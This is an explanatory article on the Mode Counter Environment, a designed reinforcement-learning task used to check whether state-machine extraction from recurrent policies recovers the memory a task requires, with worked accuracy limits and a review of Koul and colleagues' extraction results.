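# Test environments for checking whether interpretability methods recover the memory a policy uses

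## What does it mean for a policy to use memory, and why test it in a designed environment?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The rule it uses to choose them is its policy, which is usually a neural network. In many tasks, the agent cannot observe everything relevant at each moment, so the network has to carry information forward from earlier moments to do well. Recurrent networks do this with a hidden state, a vector of numbers that they update at every time step. People cannot tell what these numbers represent just by looking at them. Interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, has produced several kinds of tools for finding out what a policy remembers and whether that memory affects its actions.

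Interpretability methods need testing too, and one way to do it is to design a task whose author can say beforehand what good play requires, whether that is remembering, counting, looking at the current observation, or some mixture. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, built a family of such tasks, the Mode Counter Environment, to check a method that turns a recurrent network into a small state diagram. The results of such a check need careful interpretation because a policy's "memory" can mean what its task demands, what its network holds, or what its actions depend on.

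### Acting without seeing everything

At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, which is just a number. In chess the observation (the board) holds nearly everything a player needs. In a card game with a face-down discard pile it doesn't, and a player who remembers the discards has an edge. The standard model for tasks like the card game is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has seven components:

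- S, the set of states the environment can be in
- A, the set of actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(o | s), the probability of receiving observation o when the true state is s
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as one now

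The agent never receives s itself, only o. Its aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γ^t r(t)].

*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. An agent on a grid has to reach a cookie, but a force drags it down, so that nine out of ten attempts to move up end in a move down. Pressing a button switches the force off, or back on. The state consists of the agent's position and whether the force is on, but the agent observes only its position. The best plan is to press the button and then head for the cookie. An agent that uses only the current observation can't follow this plan properly, because a square looks the same before and after the press, but a single bit of memory is enough to fix this.

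In general the agent has its history to go on, the full sequence of observations and actions up to now: o(0), a(0), o(1), a(1), …, o(t). Ignoring it can be costly. Toro Icarte and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Singh and others that the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with access to the history. But the history grows at every step, and most of it is usually dead weight. The belief is a more compact summary: the probability distribution over the environment's true state, given everything observed and done so far. After action a and new observation o, the belief b changes to

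b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where the sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. Suppose, as a variation on the cookie task, that the force starts on or off with equal probability, and that moves up always succeed when it is off. The agent tries to move up and does move up. With the force on, this had a chance of 0.1; with it off, a chance of 1. The belief that the force is on therefore falls from 1/2 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1/11. Had the agent moved down instead, it could be certain that the force was on.

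To act optimally, a policy needs only a sufficient statistic of the history, which is a summary that keeps everything relevant to choosing an action. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) traces this principle to Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998). The belief is one such summary. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) constructed a linear recurrent network that exactly reproduces the belief, in logarithmic form, when the environment's hidden state changes deterministically.

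### How a recurrent network carries the past

Koul and colleagues describe a recurrent policy with two formulas. The network first extracts features f(t) from the observation, for instance with image-processing layers if the observation is a picture. Then

h(t+1) = δ(f(t), h(t)) and a(t) = π(h(t))

where h is the hidden state, δ is the update rule that training has shaped, and π turns the hidden state into an action. Read literally, the formulas let an observation affect only the following action. When the same researchers record a network's behaviour, though, they pair each observation with the state it leads to and the action chosen from that state. In effect the network takes in the observation and then acts.

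A common form of δ is the gated recurrent unit (GRU). For each number in the hidden state, an "update gate" between 0 and 1 sets how far the old value moves toward a new candidate value, and a "reset gate" sets how much the old state contributes to that candidate. If the update gates approach 1 and the reset gates approach 0, the hidden state reflects only the current observation. Every action of a recurrent policy passes through h, even if the policy forgets everything at every step, so having a hidden state doesn't show that a policy uses memory.

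### Three ways to boil an egg

Consider a cook who wants to take an egg out of the pan at the right moment.

One cook puts a colour-changing timer in the water with the egg and takes the egg out when the timer turns dark. This policy is reactive, meaning that its action depends only on the current observation. Someone who had just walked into the kitchen could follow it by looking at the timer.

Another cook puts the pan on the stove, counts twelve minutes while facing away, and takes the egg out. This is an open-loop policy. The action depends only on elapsed time, or on the cook's own internal sequence, and not on what happens in the pan. It works well enough if the stove always behaves the same way.

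A third cook watches for the water to boil and counts seven minutes from then. This is a memory-and-observation policy, and unlike the other two, it requires the cook to know when to look. The cook needs to watch the pan until the water boils, because that is when the count starts, but has nothing more to learn from it afterwards.

Open-loop policies count as using memory, even though they don't remember what they observed. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a task with a single possible observation and three actions, which gives a reward of 1 if the agent performs the actions in the right order and 0 otherwise. Because the observation never changes, an agent without memory cannot tell whether it is at the beginning or the end. The best it can do is pick actions at random, which gives it a 1 in 27 chance of success.

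### Required, stored and used

A task requires information if no policy can play optimally without it. A network stores the information if its hidden state varies with it, so that the information could in principle be decoded from that state. A policy uses the information if changing it changes the policy's actions. These are facts about the task, the hidden state and the policy's behaviour, and any one of them can hold without the others.

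Take a task in which a cue, red or blue, appears at the start, and the agent has to give an answer some steps later. Small changes to the reward and the policy pull the three facts apart:

| Situation | Cue required? | Cue stored? | Cue used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only naming the cue earns reward; the policy has no memory and guesses | yes | no | no |
| Only the answer "red" earns reward; a recurrent policy always gives it, while its hidden state still differs with the cue | no | yes | no |
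| Any answer earns reward; the cue stays in view, and a policy without memory names it | no | no | yes |

The middle row is plausible because a network can hold worthless information without learning to do so. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, set the recurrent parts of their networks to random values and trained only the surrounding layers. On a task with a one-bit cue followed by a string of blank observations, agents with an untrained GRU answered correctly every time at delays of up to 128 steps, the same limit as the trained version. With another architecture, the linear recurrent unit, the untrained version was perfect up to 256 steps and the trained one up to 512. The surrounding layers learned to use the cue because the task rewarded it, but the recurrent part held the cue without any training. Finding a piece of information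 in a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that the task required it or that the policy relies on it.

It is just as common for a policy to use memory it doesn't need. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) gives the analogy of a driver who has two equally good routes to a shop and picks one according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The driver's behaviour depends on the thermometer, even though always taking the same route would work equally well.

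If a policy uses information it can no longer observe, something must have stored that information. Usually the hidden state stores it, but the environment can too, as when a cook turns over an hourglass instead of remembering when the cooking started.

Even the "required" column is easy to get wrong. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) distinguish the length of history a policy receives from the length its actions depend on, which they call its policy memory length. They prove that the optimal policy with the shortest memory needs no more history than is needed to predict the next reward and observation. This is an upper limit, and the actual requirement can be far lower. In a benchmark task named Repeat First, which rewards the agent for repeatedly naming its first observation, the limit is the whole episode, up to 831 steps. The actual requirement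 is only 2 steps, because an agent that answered correctly last time can repeat its last answer.

### What the methods look at

State-machine extraction replaces a policy's continuous hidden states and observations with a limited set of symbols and records which state follows which. The result is a Moore machine, a diagram in which each state has one action. A reader can check whether the arrows between states depend on the observation, the previous state or both.

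Attribution gives each input a score for its influence on an output. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the simplest version of this score as the network's output minus its output with that input removed or altered. For a recurrent policy, the inputs include past observations. Danesh and colleagues stress that attribution scores explain one decision at a time, whereas a state machine describes the whole policy.

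Probing trains a separate model to read a chosen quantity, such as the colour of the cue, from the hidden state. A probe can succeed on activity that has no causal connection to the output, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the network stores the quantity, but it doesn't establish that the policy uses it.

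Intervention means deliberately changing an input or a hidden state and watching the behaviour. This also works for memory outside the network. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a test on a programming agent that saves notes to files. Three copies of the agent continue from the same point, one with its notes intact, one with them blanked and one with them shuffled. Everything else is identical, so any drop in the success rate comes from the change to the notes' content.

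### Why fix the answer in advance

In a known-answer test, the designer writes an environment whose rules determine what optimal play requires, then trains a policy until it plays optimally. The designer then applies the interpretability method to the policy and compares the method's output with that requirement.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two things that people call the ground truth of an explanation: what determines the right answer in the data, and what the model relies on, sensibly or not. A designed environment fixes the first, while an interpretability method is supposed to report the second. Training the policy to play optimally connects them, because an optimal policy must use whatever the task requires, so a method that misses it has made a mistake. If the policy plays badly, a method that finds no memory may be right, because the policy may never have learned to remember.

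A policy that plays optimally must use everything the task requires, but it may also use more, as the driver with the thermometer does.

Test tasks should include negative cases, with at least one task that needs no memory and another that needs no observation. If every task required both, a method that reported "this policy uses memory and observations" for any network would get full marks. Real methods can have a similar flaw. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and others that some gradient-based attribution methods produce maps that do not depend on the model. On a task that needs no memory, a report of memory use would be suspect. The Mode Counter Environment has versions of both negative cases, as well as one that needs memory and observation together. Negative cases can also come from fully observable twins, which are copies of partially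 observable tasks that reveal the whole state. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built a collection of such pairs in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*.

If a method reports memory use in a negative case, where the task needs no memory, either the method is wrong or the policy has learned to use memory unnecessarily. Intervention can help to decide between these explanations. If altering the remembered content changes the policy's actions, the policy does use that memory.

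An ordinary video game would be more realistic than a designed environment, but nobody has worked out the smallest machine that plays it perfectly, so there is no known answer to check a method against. Koul and colleagues say they had no preconception of what their method ought to find in Atari games. A game may also allow several equally good strategies that make different demands on memory. In a fully deterministic game, some fixed sequence of actions does as well as any policy that responds to what it observes, so a high score doesn't show which kind of policy the network has learned. Human intuition is a poor substitute for a known answer, because people tend to assume that a player who wins must be watching the ball.

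Researchers can also get a known answer by building the network instead of the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes work that compiles a simple program into a network's weights, so the mechanism is known in full detail. Testing against known answers can separate good methods from bad. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, supported the value of attribution but cast doubt on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into features, as a way of recovering known causal variables. However, a compiled network isn't trained, and a method that works on its orderly internals may work less well on a trained network. In a designed environment, the networks are trained in the usual way, and the designer knows what they must achieve but not how they achieve it.

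## How does the Mode Counter Environment decide what a policy must remember?

The Mode Counter Environment (MCE) is in one of several modes at every step, and the agent has to choose the action that matches the current mode. The agent can't see the mode directly. It receives a number between 0 and 1, which reveals the mode at some steps and is pure noise at others. The designer chooses how long each mode lasts, which mode comes next and when the number is informative. These choices determine whether perfect play requires memory, observation or both.

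### The rules

Koul and colleagues define an MCE by four settings:

- M, the number of modes, which is also the number of actions
- Δ(m), the lifespan of mode m, meaning how many steps it lasts each time it comes up
- P(m′ | m), the probability that mode m′ follows mode m (P also covers the choice of the initial mode)
- C, the count set, which lists the points in a mode's life at which the observation is informative

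The environment's state is a pair (m, c), where m is the current mode and c is the number of steps it has lasted. The count c starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each step. Once c equals Δ(m) − 1, the lifespan is over, so the environment draws the next mode from P and resets the count to 0. Although the definition doesn't mention it, the count has to reset even when the same mode is drawn twice in a row. Otherwise a mode with a lifespan of 1 could never end after a repeat.

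The observation depends on the count. If c is in C, the environment picks a random number from the slice of the range that belongs to mode m. Otherwise, it picks one from the whole range. With four modes the slices are quarters, so a number up to 0.25 stands for mode 1, a number from 0.25 to 0.5 for mode 2, and so on. Koul and colleagues give the slice as m/M to (m + 1)/M, but this is off by one. For mode 4 of 4 it gives 1 to 1.25, which is outside the permitted range. The correct formula is (m − 1)/M to m/M, which matches their diagram of the machines.

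The agent earns a reward of 1 at the end of the episode only if it chose the correct action at every step. The evaluation was apparently more lenient, because Koul and colleagues report some average scores of 0.99 over 50 test episodes. That average is impossible if every episode scores 0 or 1, since 49 successes give 0.98 and 50 give 1.

An MCE is semi-Markov, meaning that the chance of leaving a mode depends on how long it has lasted. Each mode has a fixed length, so an agent that knows the mode and counts the steps spent in it can tell exactly when the next one will begin. In the simplest models of hidden change, the chance of leaving a state is the same at every step, so counting steps does not help predict a change.

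### Three versions of one game

In their paper, Koul and colleagues used three instances, named Amnesia, Blind and Tracker, each with four modes. In their code, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)*, they also call the environment Gold Rush and label the instances "read", "blind" and "sneak".

| Instance | Lifespans | Order of modes | Count set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | all 1 | random | {0} |
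| Blind | can be longer than 1 | fixed | empty |
| Tracker | can be longer than 1 | random | {0} |

In Amnesia every mode lasts a single step, so the count is always 0. Since 0 is in C, every observation is informative, and the agent can read the correct action off the current number without any memory. It still needs the observation because the order of the modes is random. The natural reading of the paper is that all four modes are equally likely to come next, whatever came before. If the order were fixed, a policy could also play perfectly by producing a fixed sequence of actions, as in a deterministic game.

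Blind has an empty count set, so every observation is noise. The initial mode and the order of the modes are fixed, so the step number alone determines the mode. An agent can therefore play perfectly, but only by counting steps. If the order were random, no agent could play perfectly, because the observations carry no information about the mode. Counting is harder when modes last several steps, because the agent can't tell from its last action alone whether to repeat it or move on. If each mode lasted one step, remembering the last action would be enough.

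Tracker differs from Amnesia only in having longer lifespans. The count set is still {0}, but 0 is now just the first step of a mode's lifespan. The agent has to look at that step because the order is random, and remember the mode afterwards because the numbers that follow are noise. It also has to count to know when the next informative number is due.

The table below shows eight steps of a possible Tracker episode in which mode 1 lasts 1 step, mode 2 lasts 2, mode 3 lasts 3 and mode 4 lasts 4. The last column gives the actions of a reactive policy that always names the quarter the current number falls in.

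| Step | Mode and count | Observation | Informative? | Correct action | Reactive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 0.61 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 0.12 | no | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | 0.88 | no | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 0.40 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 0.07 | no | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 0.19 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | (4, 0) | 0.93 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | (4, 1) | 0.55 | no | 4 | 3 |

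At steps 4 and 5 the agent receives two numbers from the lowest quarter. It has to ignore 0.07 and act on 0.19, but it can't tell which to act on from the numbers alone.

### The smallest machine for each instance

The rules are simple enough that one can work out by hand the smallest Moore machine that plays each instance perfectly. Koul and colleagues give 4 states for Amnesia and 10 each for Blind and Tracker. They don't list the lifespans behind these numbers in the text. Lifespans of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are a convenient example because they add up to 10, but so do eight other combinations of four lifespans.

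For Tracker, a perfect player always knows both the mode and the count, so one machine state for each possible pair (m, c) is enough. Modes 1 to 4 contribute one, two, three and four pairs, which makes 10. A smaller machine would have to use one state for two different pairs. Pairs with different modes can't share a state, because they need different actions and each state of a Moore machine has only one. Pairs with the same mode can't share one either. For example, (4, 0) and (4, 1) have the same correct action, but three steps later the first has led to (4, 3), where action 4 is still correct, and the second to the start of a new mode. So the minimum is 10, and in general it is the sum of the lifespans.

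In Blind, the same ten pairs occur, but they form a single loop because mode 1 always leads to mode 2, mode 2 to mode 3, and so on. The loop contains no shorter repeating pattern, so it can't be reduced to fewer states. In Amnesia, the count is always 0, which leaves one state for each mode.

Some of the transitions look like this:

| Instance | Current state | Next observation | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
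| Amnesia | 1 | third quarter | 3 |
| Amnesia | 4 | third quarter | 3 |
| Blind | (3, 1) | anything | (3, 2) |
| Blind | (3, 2) | anything | (4, 0) |
| Blind | (4, 3) | anything | (1, 0) |
| Tracker | (3, 1) | anything | (3, 2) |
| Tracker | (3, 2) | first quarter | (1, 0) |
| Tracker | (3, 2) | second quarter | (2, 0) |
| Tracker | (3, 2) | third quarter | (3, 0) |
| Tracker | (3, 2) | fourth quarter | (4, 0) |

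A decision point is a state from which the next state depends on the observation. All four of Amnesia's states are decision points, and none of Blind's are. Tracker has ten states, and four of them are decision points. These are (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3), the last step of each mode. Amnesia and Tracker need four observation symbols, one for each quarter, while Blind needs only one because every number has the same effect.

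The machine takes in an observation before it acts, so it also needs an initial state. In Amnesia and Tracker, any decision point can serve as the initial state. In Blind, if the episode opens with mode 1, the machine can start from (4, 3). None of the three needs an extra state for this.

Amnesia's machine has four states although the task needs no memory, because each of the four actions needs its own state. The number of states is therefore not a measure of memory. The arrows show that the past is irrelevant, because a number from the third quarter, for example, leads to state 3 from every state. The machine also doesn't determine how a network should represent its count. A network could count up from the start of a mode or down to its end, and either way it would have to tell the same ten situations apart.

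The machine can be this small because, in an MCE that allows perfect play, the belief contains only a single pair from the first observation onward, or even earlier in Blind. In most partially observable environments, the belief spreads over many states and can take infinitely many values.

### How well can a policy do without memory, or without looking?

The all-or-nothing reward is a poor guide to what restricted policies can achieve, because nearly all of them score close to zero. An open-loop policy in Amnesia has a chance of 1/4 of being right at each step, so its chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake is about one in a trillion. The share of steps on which a policy is right, averaged over a long run, is more informative. Koul and colleagues don't report this figure for restricted policies, but it follows from the rules. With lifespans of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and with every mode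 equally likely to come next in Amnesia and Tracker, the best possible accuracies are:

| Instance | Reactive | Open-loop | Free to use both memory and observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Blind | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tracker | 0.55 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Amnesia's figures arise because a reactive policy determines the mode from each number, while an open-loop policy has to guess among four equally likely modes.

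In Blind, a reactive policy receives only noise, so it can't do better than always choosing the same action. The best choice is action 4, because mode 4 takes up four of every ten steps. An open-loop policy that follows the loop is always right.

The calculation for Tracker is longer. On average, each mode comes up equally often, and each time a mode comes up, it passes through each of its counts once. Over a long run, each of the ten pairs (m, c) therefore accounts for a tenth of all steps.

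The best open-loop policy always chooses action 4, which is correct on 40% of steps. Knowing the step number helps a little at the start of an episode, when there are few possible histories. But the random lifespans soon create so many possible timings that the step number stops being useful.

The best reactive policy has to settle on an action for each quarter. (The exact number within a quarter makes no difference, because all numbers in it are equally likely.) The pair (1, 0) takes up 0.1 of the steps, and its observation is always in the first quarter. The six uninformative pairs, such as (4, 2), also take up 0.1 each, but their observations spread evenly over the quarters, which puts 0.025 in each. Adding these up by mode gives the share of all steps that fall into each combination:

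| Observation | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | **0.100** | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| Second quarter | 0 | **0.125** | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| Third quarter | 0 | 0.025 | **0.150** | 0.075 |
| Fourth quarter | 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 | **0.175** |

In every row, the largest entry belongs to the mode that the quarter stands for. The best reactive policy therefore treats every number as informative, and its accuracy is 0.100 + 0.125 + 0.150 + 0.175 = 0.55. It is always right on the 40% of steps that are informative and right by chance on 25% of the rest.

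Given these limits, a policy that is right on more than 55% of steps over a long run of Tracker must be using memory, and one that is right on more than 40% must be using observations.

The limits depend partly on the lifespans. If these were 7, 1, 1 and 1, a policy that always gave the same answer would be right on 70% of steps in both Blind and Tracker, and a high score would prove much less. Lifespans of 3, 3, 2 and 2 would lower that figure to 30%. But Tracker's reactive limit of 0.55 holds for any four lifespans that add up to 10, as long as none is longer than 5.

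A designer can also adjust the need for memory by changing the count set. With the original lifespans and C = {0, 1}, seven of the ten pairs are informative and the reactive limit in Tracker rises to 0.775. The limit rises to 0.925 with C = {0, 1, 2}, and a reactive policy plays perfectly with C = {0, 1, 2, 3}. The count 0 has to stay in the set because if the informative number came even a step late, the agent would have to guess at the start of every mode.

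*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) calls an environment "memory-improvable" if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less. Blind and Tracker meet this criterion, but Amnesia doesn't. The criterion doesn't distinguish Blind from Tracker because it doesn't measure how well an agent could do without observing anything, which the open-loop column shows.

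### Why the agent's actions change nothing

In an MCE, the agent's actions do not affect the modes or the observations. The next mode depends only on the current one, and the observation depends only on the mode and the count. An agent in Tracker that chooses action 2 gets the same sequence of numbers as one that chooses action 4.

The agent in a Mode Counter Environment can't store information in its surroundings, so if a policy's actions reflect an earlier observation, the network must have carried that information forward.

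The choice also makes accuracy simple to calculate, because the agent's actions don't affect the modes. It makes training easier too. Since the best policy is known, Koul and colleagues could train their networks to imitate it instead of waiting for them to produce a flawless episode by chance. Imitation often runs into trouble when a learner's small mistakes take it into situations its teacher never met, but that can't happen in this environment.

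An MCE is less realistic than most tasks that people care about, because the policy's actions have no consequences. It therefore doesn't test whether a method can separate a policy's memory from the traces that the policy leaves in its environment.

### Why the agent has to count

The other important choice is to make informative and uninformative observations look alike. If Tracker sent a blank in place of each uninformative number, the agent would still have to remember the mode, but it could stop counting. It would keep its action whenever it received a blank and change it whenever it received a number. The smallest machine would then have only four states, with blanks as a fifth observation symbol. The real Tracker requires six more states only because its uninformative numbers look like informative ones.

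Taken on its own, an informative number is indistinguishable from noise. A new mode is equally likely to be any of the four, so the informative number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as noise is. In all three instances, the agent therefore receives a stream of independent random numbers with the same distribution. No statistical analysis of the numbers alone could tell Amnesia from Blind or find the informative moments in Tracker. As Koul and colleagues put it, the agent has to use memory to determine when it needs to "pay attention".

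The effect of losing count depends on the instance. Amnesia requires no counting, so the problem doesn't arise. In Blind, a policy that loses count can't recover, because nothing the agent observes can correct the error. If the policy falls one step behind, it is wrong at the start of every later mode, which amounts to four steps out of ten.

In Tracker, an agent that loses count can recover by chance. Suppose that in the episode shown earlier the agent looks one step too early, at step 2. It mistakes the noise value 0.88 for a sign of mode 4 and chooses action 4 for four steps, all of them wrong. It looks again at step 6, which happens to be the start of a new mode, and is back in step from then on, though nothing ever indicated that it had made a mistake. An agent that knew it had lost count could recover deliberately by waiting for three numbers in a row from the lowest quarter, because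 the step after such a run always starts a new mode. No mode lasts more than four steps, so a new mode must begin either during the run or on the step after it. If one begins during the run, it is mode 1, and so is any mode that follows it within the run. Mode 1 lasts only one step, so the step after the run must again start a new mode.

In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) define the "memory demand structure" of a history as a set of past moments that is enough to predict the next observation and reward, and they prefer the set with the fewest moments or the most recent ones. If Tracker gave a reward at every step, the smallest set of observations that would determine the correct action at step 7 of the example would be those from steps 0, 3, 5 and 6. The number at step 6 gives the mode, but the agent needs the earlier observations to know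 that step 6 was the time to look. This chain can become very long over an episode, but the agent never has to store it, because one of ten states summarizes it at each point. An action can therefore depend on a long chain of past moments without the policy needing a large memory.

Wang and colleagues also built a task that closely resembles Amnesia. The agent receives a random number between 0 and 1 at each of 256 steps and earns a reward whenever it names the correct one of eight intervals. They make the task require memory by adding a fraction of the previous number to the current one, or subtracting it, so that the agent must know the previous number to recover the current one. As the fraction rose, the performance of agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell steadily. Changing the fraction gives a designer finer control over difficulty than changing lifespans,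 which only come in whole steps. But to play the task perfectly, an agent would have to remember a number to unlimited precision, which no finite machine can do. The task can show how well a network copes with a growing demand on its memory. Tracker can show this too, and it also supplies a complete diagram to compare with an extraction method's output.

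## Does state-machine extraction recover the known memory?

Extraction usually recovers the known memory on tasks this small. Koul and colleagues trained networks on Amnesia, Blind and Tracker, extracted a Moore machine under four settings for each, and compared these machines with the smallest ones that play perfectly. Eleven of the twelve extracted machines were exactly right. The other, for Tracker, had 50 states instead of 10. On the Tomita grammars, which also have known machines, 11 of 14 were right.

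Quantized bottleneck insertion compresses a trained network's entire memory into a small discrete code, then records which code follows which.

### Turning a network into a table

Each MCE network has a four-unit layer that turns the observation into features, an eight-unit GRU that carries the hidden state, and an output layer that gives each of the four actions a probability. The networks learned by imitating the optimal policy and matched it on all of the training data.

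The researchers then let a trained network play and recorded its feature vector f and hidden state h at every step. These vectors are continuous, so the same one hardly ever occurs twice, and a table of which vector follows which would be little more than a record of the game. To produce a useful table, the method has to group the vectors into a limited number of categories.

A quantized bottleneck network (QBN) does the sorting. It is an autoencoder, which is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and learns to rebuild the input on the other side. Each unit in a QBN's middle layer can take only the values −1, 0 and +1. In symbols,

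b(x) = D(quantize(E(x)))

where E is the encoder, quantize turns each of its outputs into one of the three values, and D is the decoder that rebuilds x. One QBN learns to rebuild the features and another learns to rebuild the hidden state. A middle layer of four units has 3⁴ = 81 possible codes, and one of eight units has 6,561.

The encoder's outputs have to lie between −1 and 1. The usual choice for this is tanh, an S-shaped function, but it is steep around zero, so the units seldom settle on the value 0. Koul and colleagues instead use a function from a 2017 note by Silviu Pitis:

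φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

φ is flat at zero because its first term has a slope of 1.5 there and its second a slope of −1.5. Like tanh, it levels off at −1 and 1. An input of 0.3 gives 0.29 under tanh but only 0.08 under φ. If quantize rounds to the nearest level, inputs between −0.55 and 0.55 become 0 under tanh, and the range widens to between −0.79 and 0.79 under φ.

Rounding also interferes with training. Networks learn by following slopes, and a rounding step is flat except where it jumps. Koul and colleagues handle this with a standard method called the straight-through estimator. The QBN rounds as usual when it computes its output, but training treats the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1.

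The next step is to insert both QBNs into the original network, one between the feature layer and the GRU and the other in the loop that carries the GRU's output back to its input. Everything the network carries from one step to the next now passes through a code. If the QBNs rebuilt their inputs perfectly, the network would behave as before. According to the software's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the program tests the hidden-state QBN in the network after every round of training and keeps the version that plays best.

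In practice the QBNs make small errors. If these hurt performance, the researchers fine-tune the combined network on recorded runs of the original policy, training it to match the original's action probabilities. They found this more stable than training it only to choose the same action. Fine-tuning is meant to reproduce the original policy rather than improve on it, but in an MCE the original already plays optimally, so matching it also trains the network to play correctly. A correct machine extracted after fine-tuning is therefore slightly weaker evidence than one extracted without it.

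The researchers then let the combined network play for a long time. At each step they record the previous hidden-state code, the feature code, the new hidden-state code and the action. If p different hidden-state codes and q different feature codes appear, the records form a table with p rows and q columns, whose cells contain the next state. This table is already a Moore machine, but it is usually larger than necessary.

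Minimisation shrinks the extracted machine by merging states that lead to the same actions whatever inputs follow. Suppose that in Blind, with lifespans of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a network uses two different codes for the last step of mode 2. Both codes produce action 2, followed by three steps of action 3, four of action 4, and so on, so they can merge. The first step of mode 2 also produces action 2, but the next action is another 2, so it must stay a separate state.

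Koul and colleagues also merge observation symbols that lead to the same next state from every state, which minimisation algorithms don't normally do.

The table has entries only for combinations that occurred. For minimisation, the researchers cite a 1959 procedure by Paull and Unger designed for tables with gaps. A gap can't prevent a merger, so two states may merge even if they would have differed on an input that never came up. This matters little in an MCE, where the random numbers eventually produce every kind of observation, but it matters more in an environment with little variety.

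### Twelve runs on three instances

Koul and colleagues tried bottlenecks of four and eight units for both the hidden state and the features. They tested each combined network over 50 episodes:

| Instance | Units (hidden state, features) | Score before → after fine-tuning | States before → after minimisation | Symbols before → after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 4, 4 | 0.98 → 1 | 7 → 4 | 5 → 4 |
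| Amnesia | 4, 8 | 0.99 → 1 | 7 → 4 | 7 → 4 |
| Amnesia | 8, 4 | 1, not needed | 6 → 4 | 5 → 4 |
| Amnesia | 8, 8 | 0.99 → 1 | 7 → 4 | 7 → 4 |
| Blind | 4, 4 | 1, not needed | 12 → 10 | 6 → 1 |
| Blind | 4, 8 | 1, not needed | 12 → 10 | 8 → 1 |
| Blind | 8, 4 | 1, not needed | 5 or 15 → 10 | 6 → 1 |
| Blind | 8, 8 | 0.78 → 1 | 13 → 10 | 8 → 1 |
| Tracker | 4, 4 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 58 → **50** | 5 → 4 |
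| Tracker | 4, 8 | 0.99 → 1 | 23 → 10 | 5 → 4 |
| Tracker | 8, 4 | 0.98 → 1 | 91 → 10 | 5 → 4 |
| Tracker | 8, 8 | 0.99 → 1 | 85 → 10 | 5 → 4 |

For one Blind run, the 2018 text of the paper gives 5 states before minimisation, while the results that Ecosyste.ms reproduces from the code repository give 15. The 5 must be a mistake, because minimisation merges states and so can't turn 5 into 10, and no machine with fewer than 10 states can play Blind perfectly. The 15 is plausible, as the other Blind runs had 12 or 13.

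The paper's text also says most runs needed no fine-tuning, but the table marks only four of the twelve as needing none. None of the Tracker runs was perfect immediately after insertion.

The twelve runs are not independent. The paper describes putting each pair of bottlenecks into "the RNN", which suggests that all four runs on an instance started from the same trained network. If so, the experiment tested the method on three networks.

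Tracker needed far more codes than Blind before minimisation, although both have ten-state machines. This is probably because a network playing Blind can learn to ignore the observations entirely. In Tracker, the network has to use them at some steps, and at the others the noise may still change the hidden state enough to change its code. Minimisation removes these variations as long as they never affect an action.

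### What went wrong in the failed run

Koul and colleagues blame the failed Tracker run on accumulated errors from the two bottlenecks. When they inserted only one, whichever it was, the network played perfectly. With both in place, the GRU receives slightly wrong features and so produces a slightly wrong hidden state. The hidden-state bottleneck may then round this to the wrong code, and the network starts its next step from that code.

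The other Tracker runs fit this diagnosis. A four-unit bottleneck worked for either the hidden state or the features when the other had eight units. A shortage of codes was not the problem, since four units provide 81 and the task needs only ten states. However, the table has only one run for each setting, so bad luck in training could also explain the failure.

The network scored 98% but produced a machine five times too large, because minimisation merges only states that behave identically from then on. If several codes stand for the second step of mode 4 and one of them occasionally skips a step, that code needs its own state. So does any code that leads to it but otherwise behaves like its neighbours. A few rare mistakes can therefore split one state into many. The number of states would have been a badly misleading measure of the policy's memory, even though the number of observation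 symbols was correct.

A policy can also lose count more often in Tracker than in Blind and still score well, because it can recover by chance in Tracker but not in Blind. This may be why the score of the one Blind network that bottleneck insertion damaged fell as far as 0.78.

### Reading memory use off the table

Each row of the table is a current state, and each column is an observation symbol. Once the table is minimal, its rows and columns show what the policy relies on.

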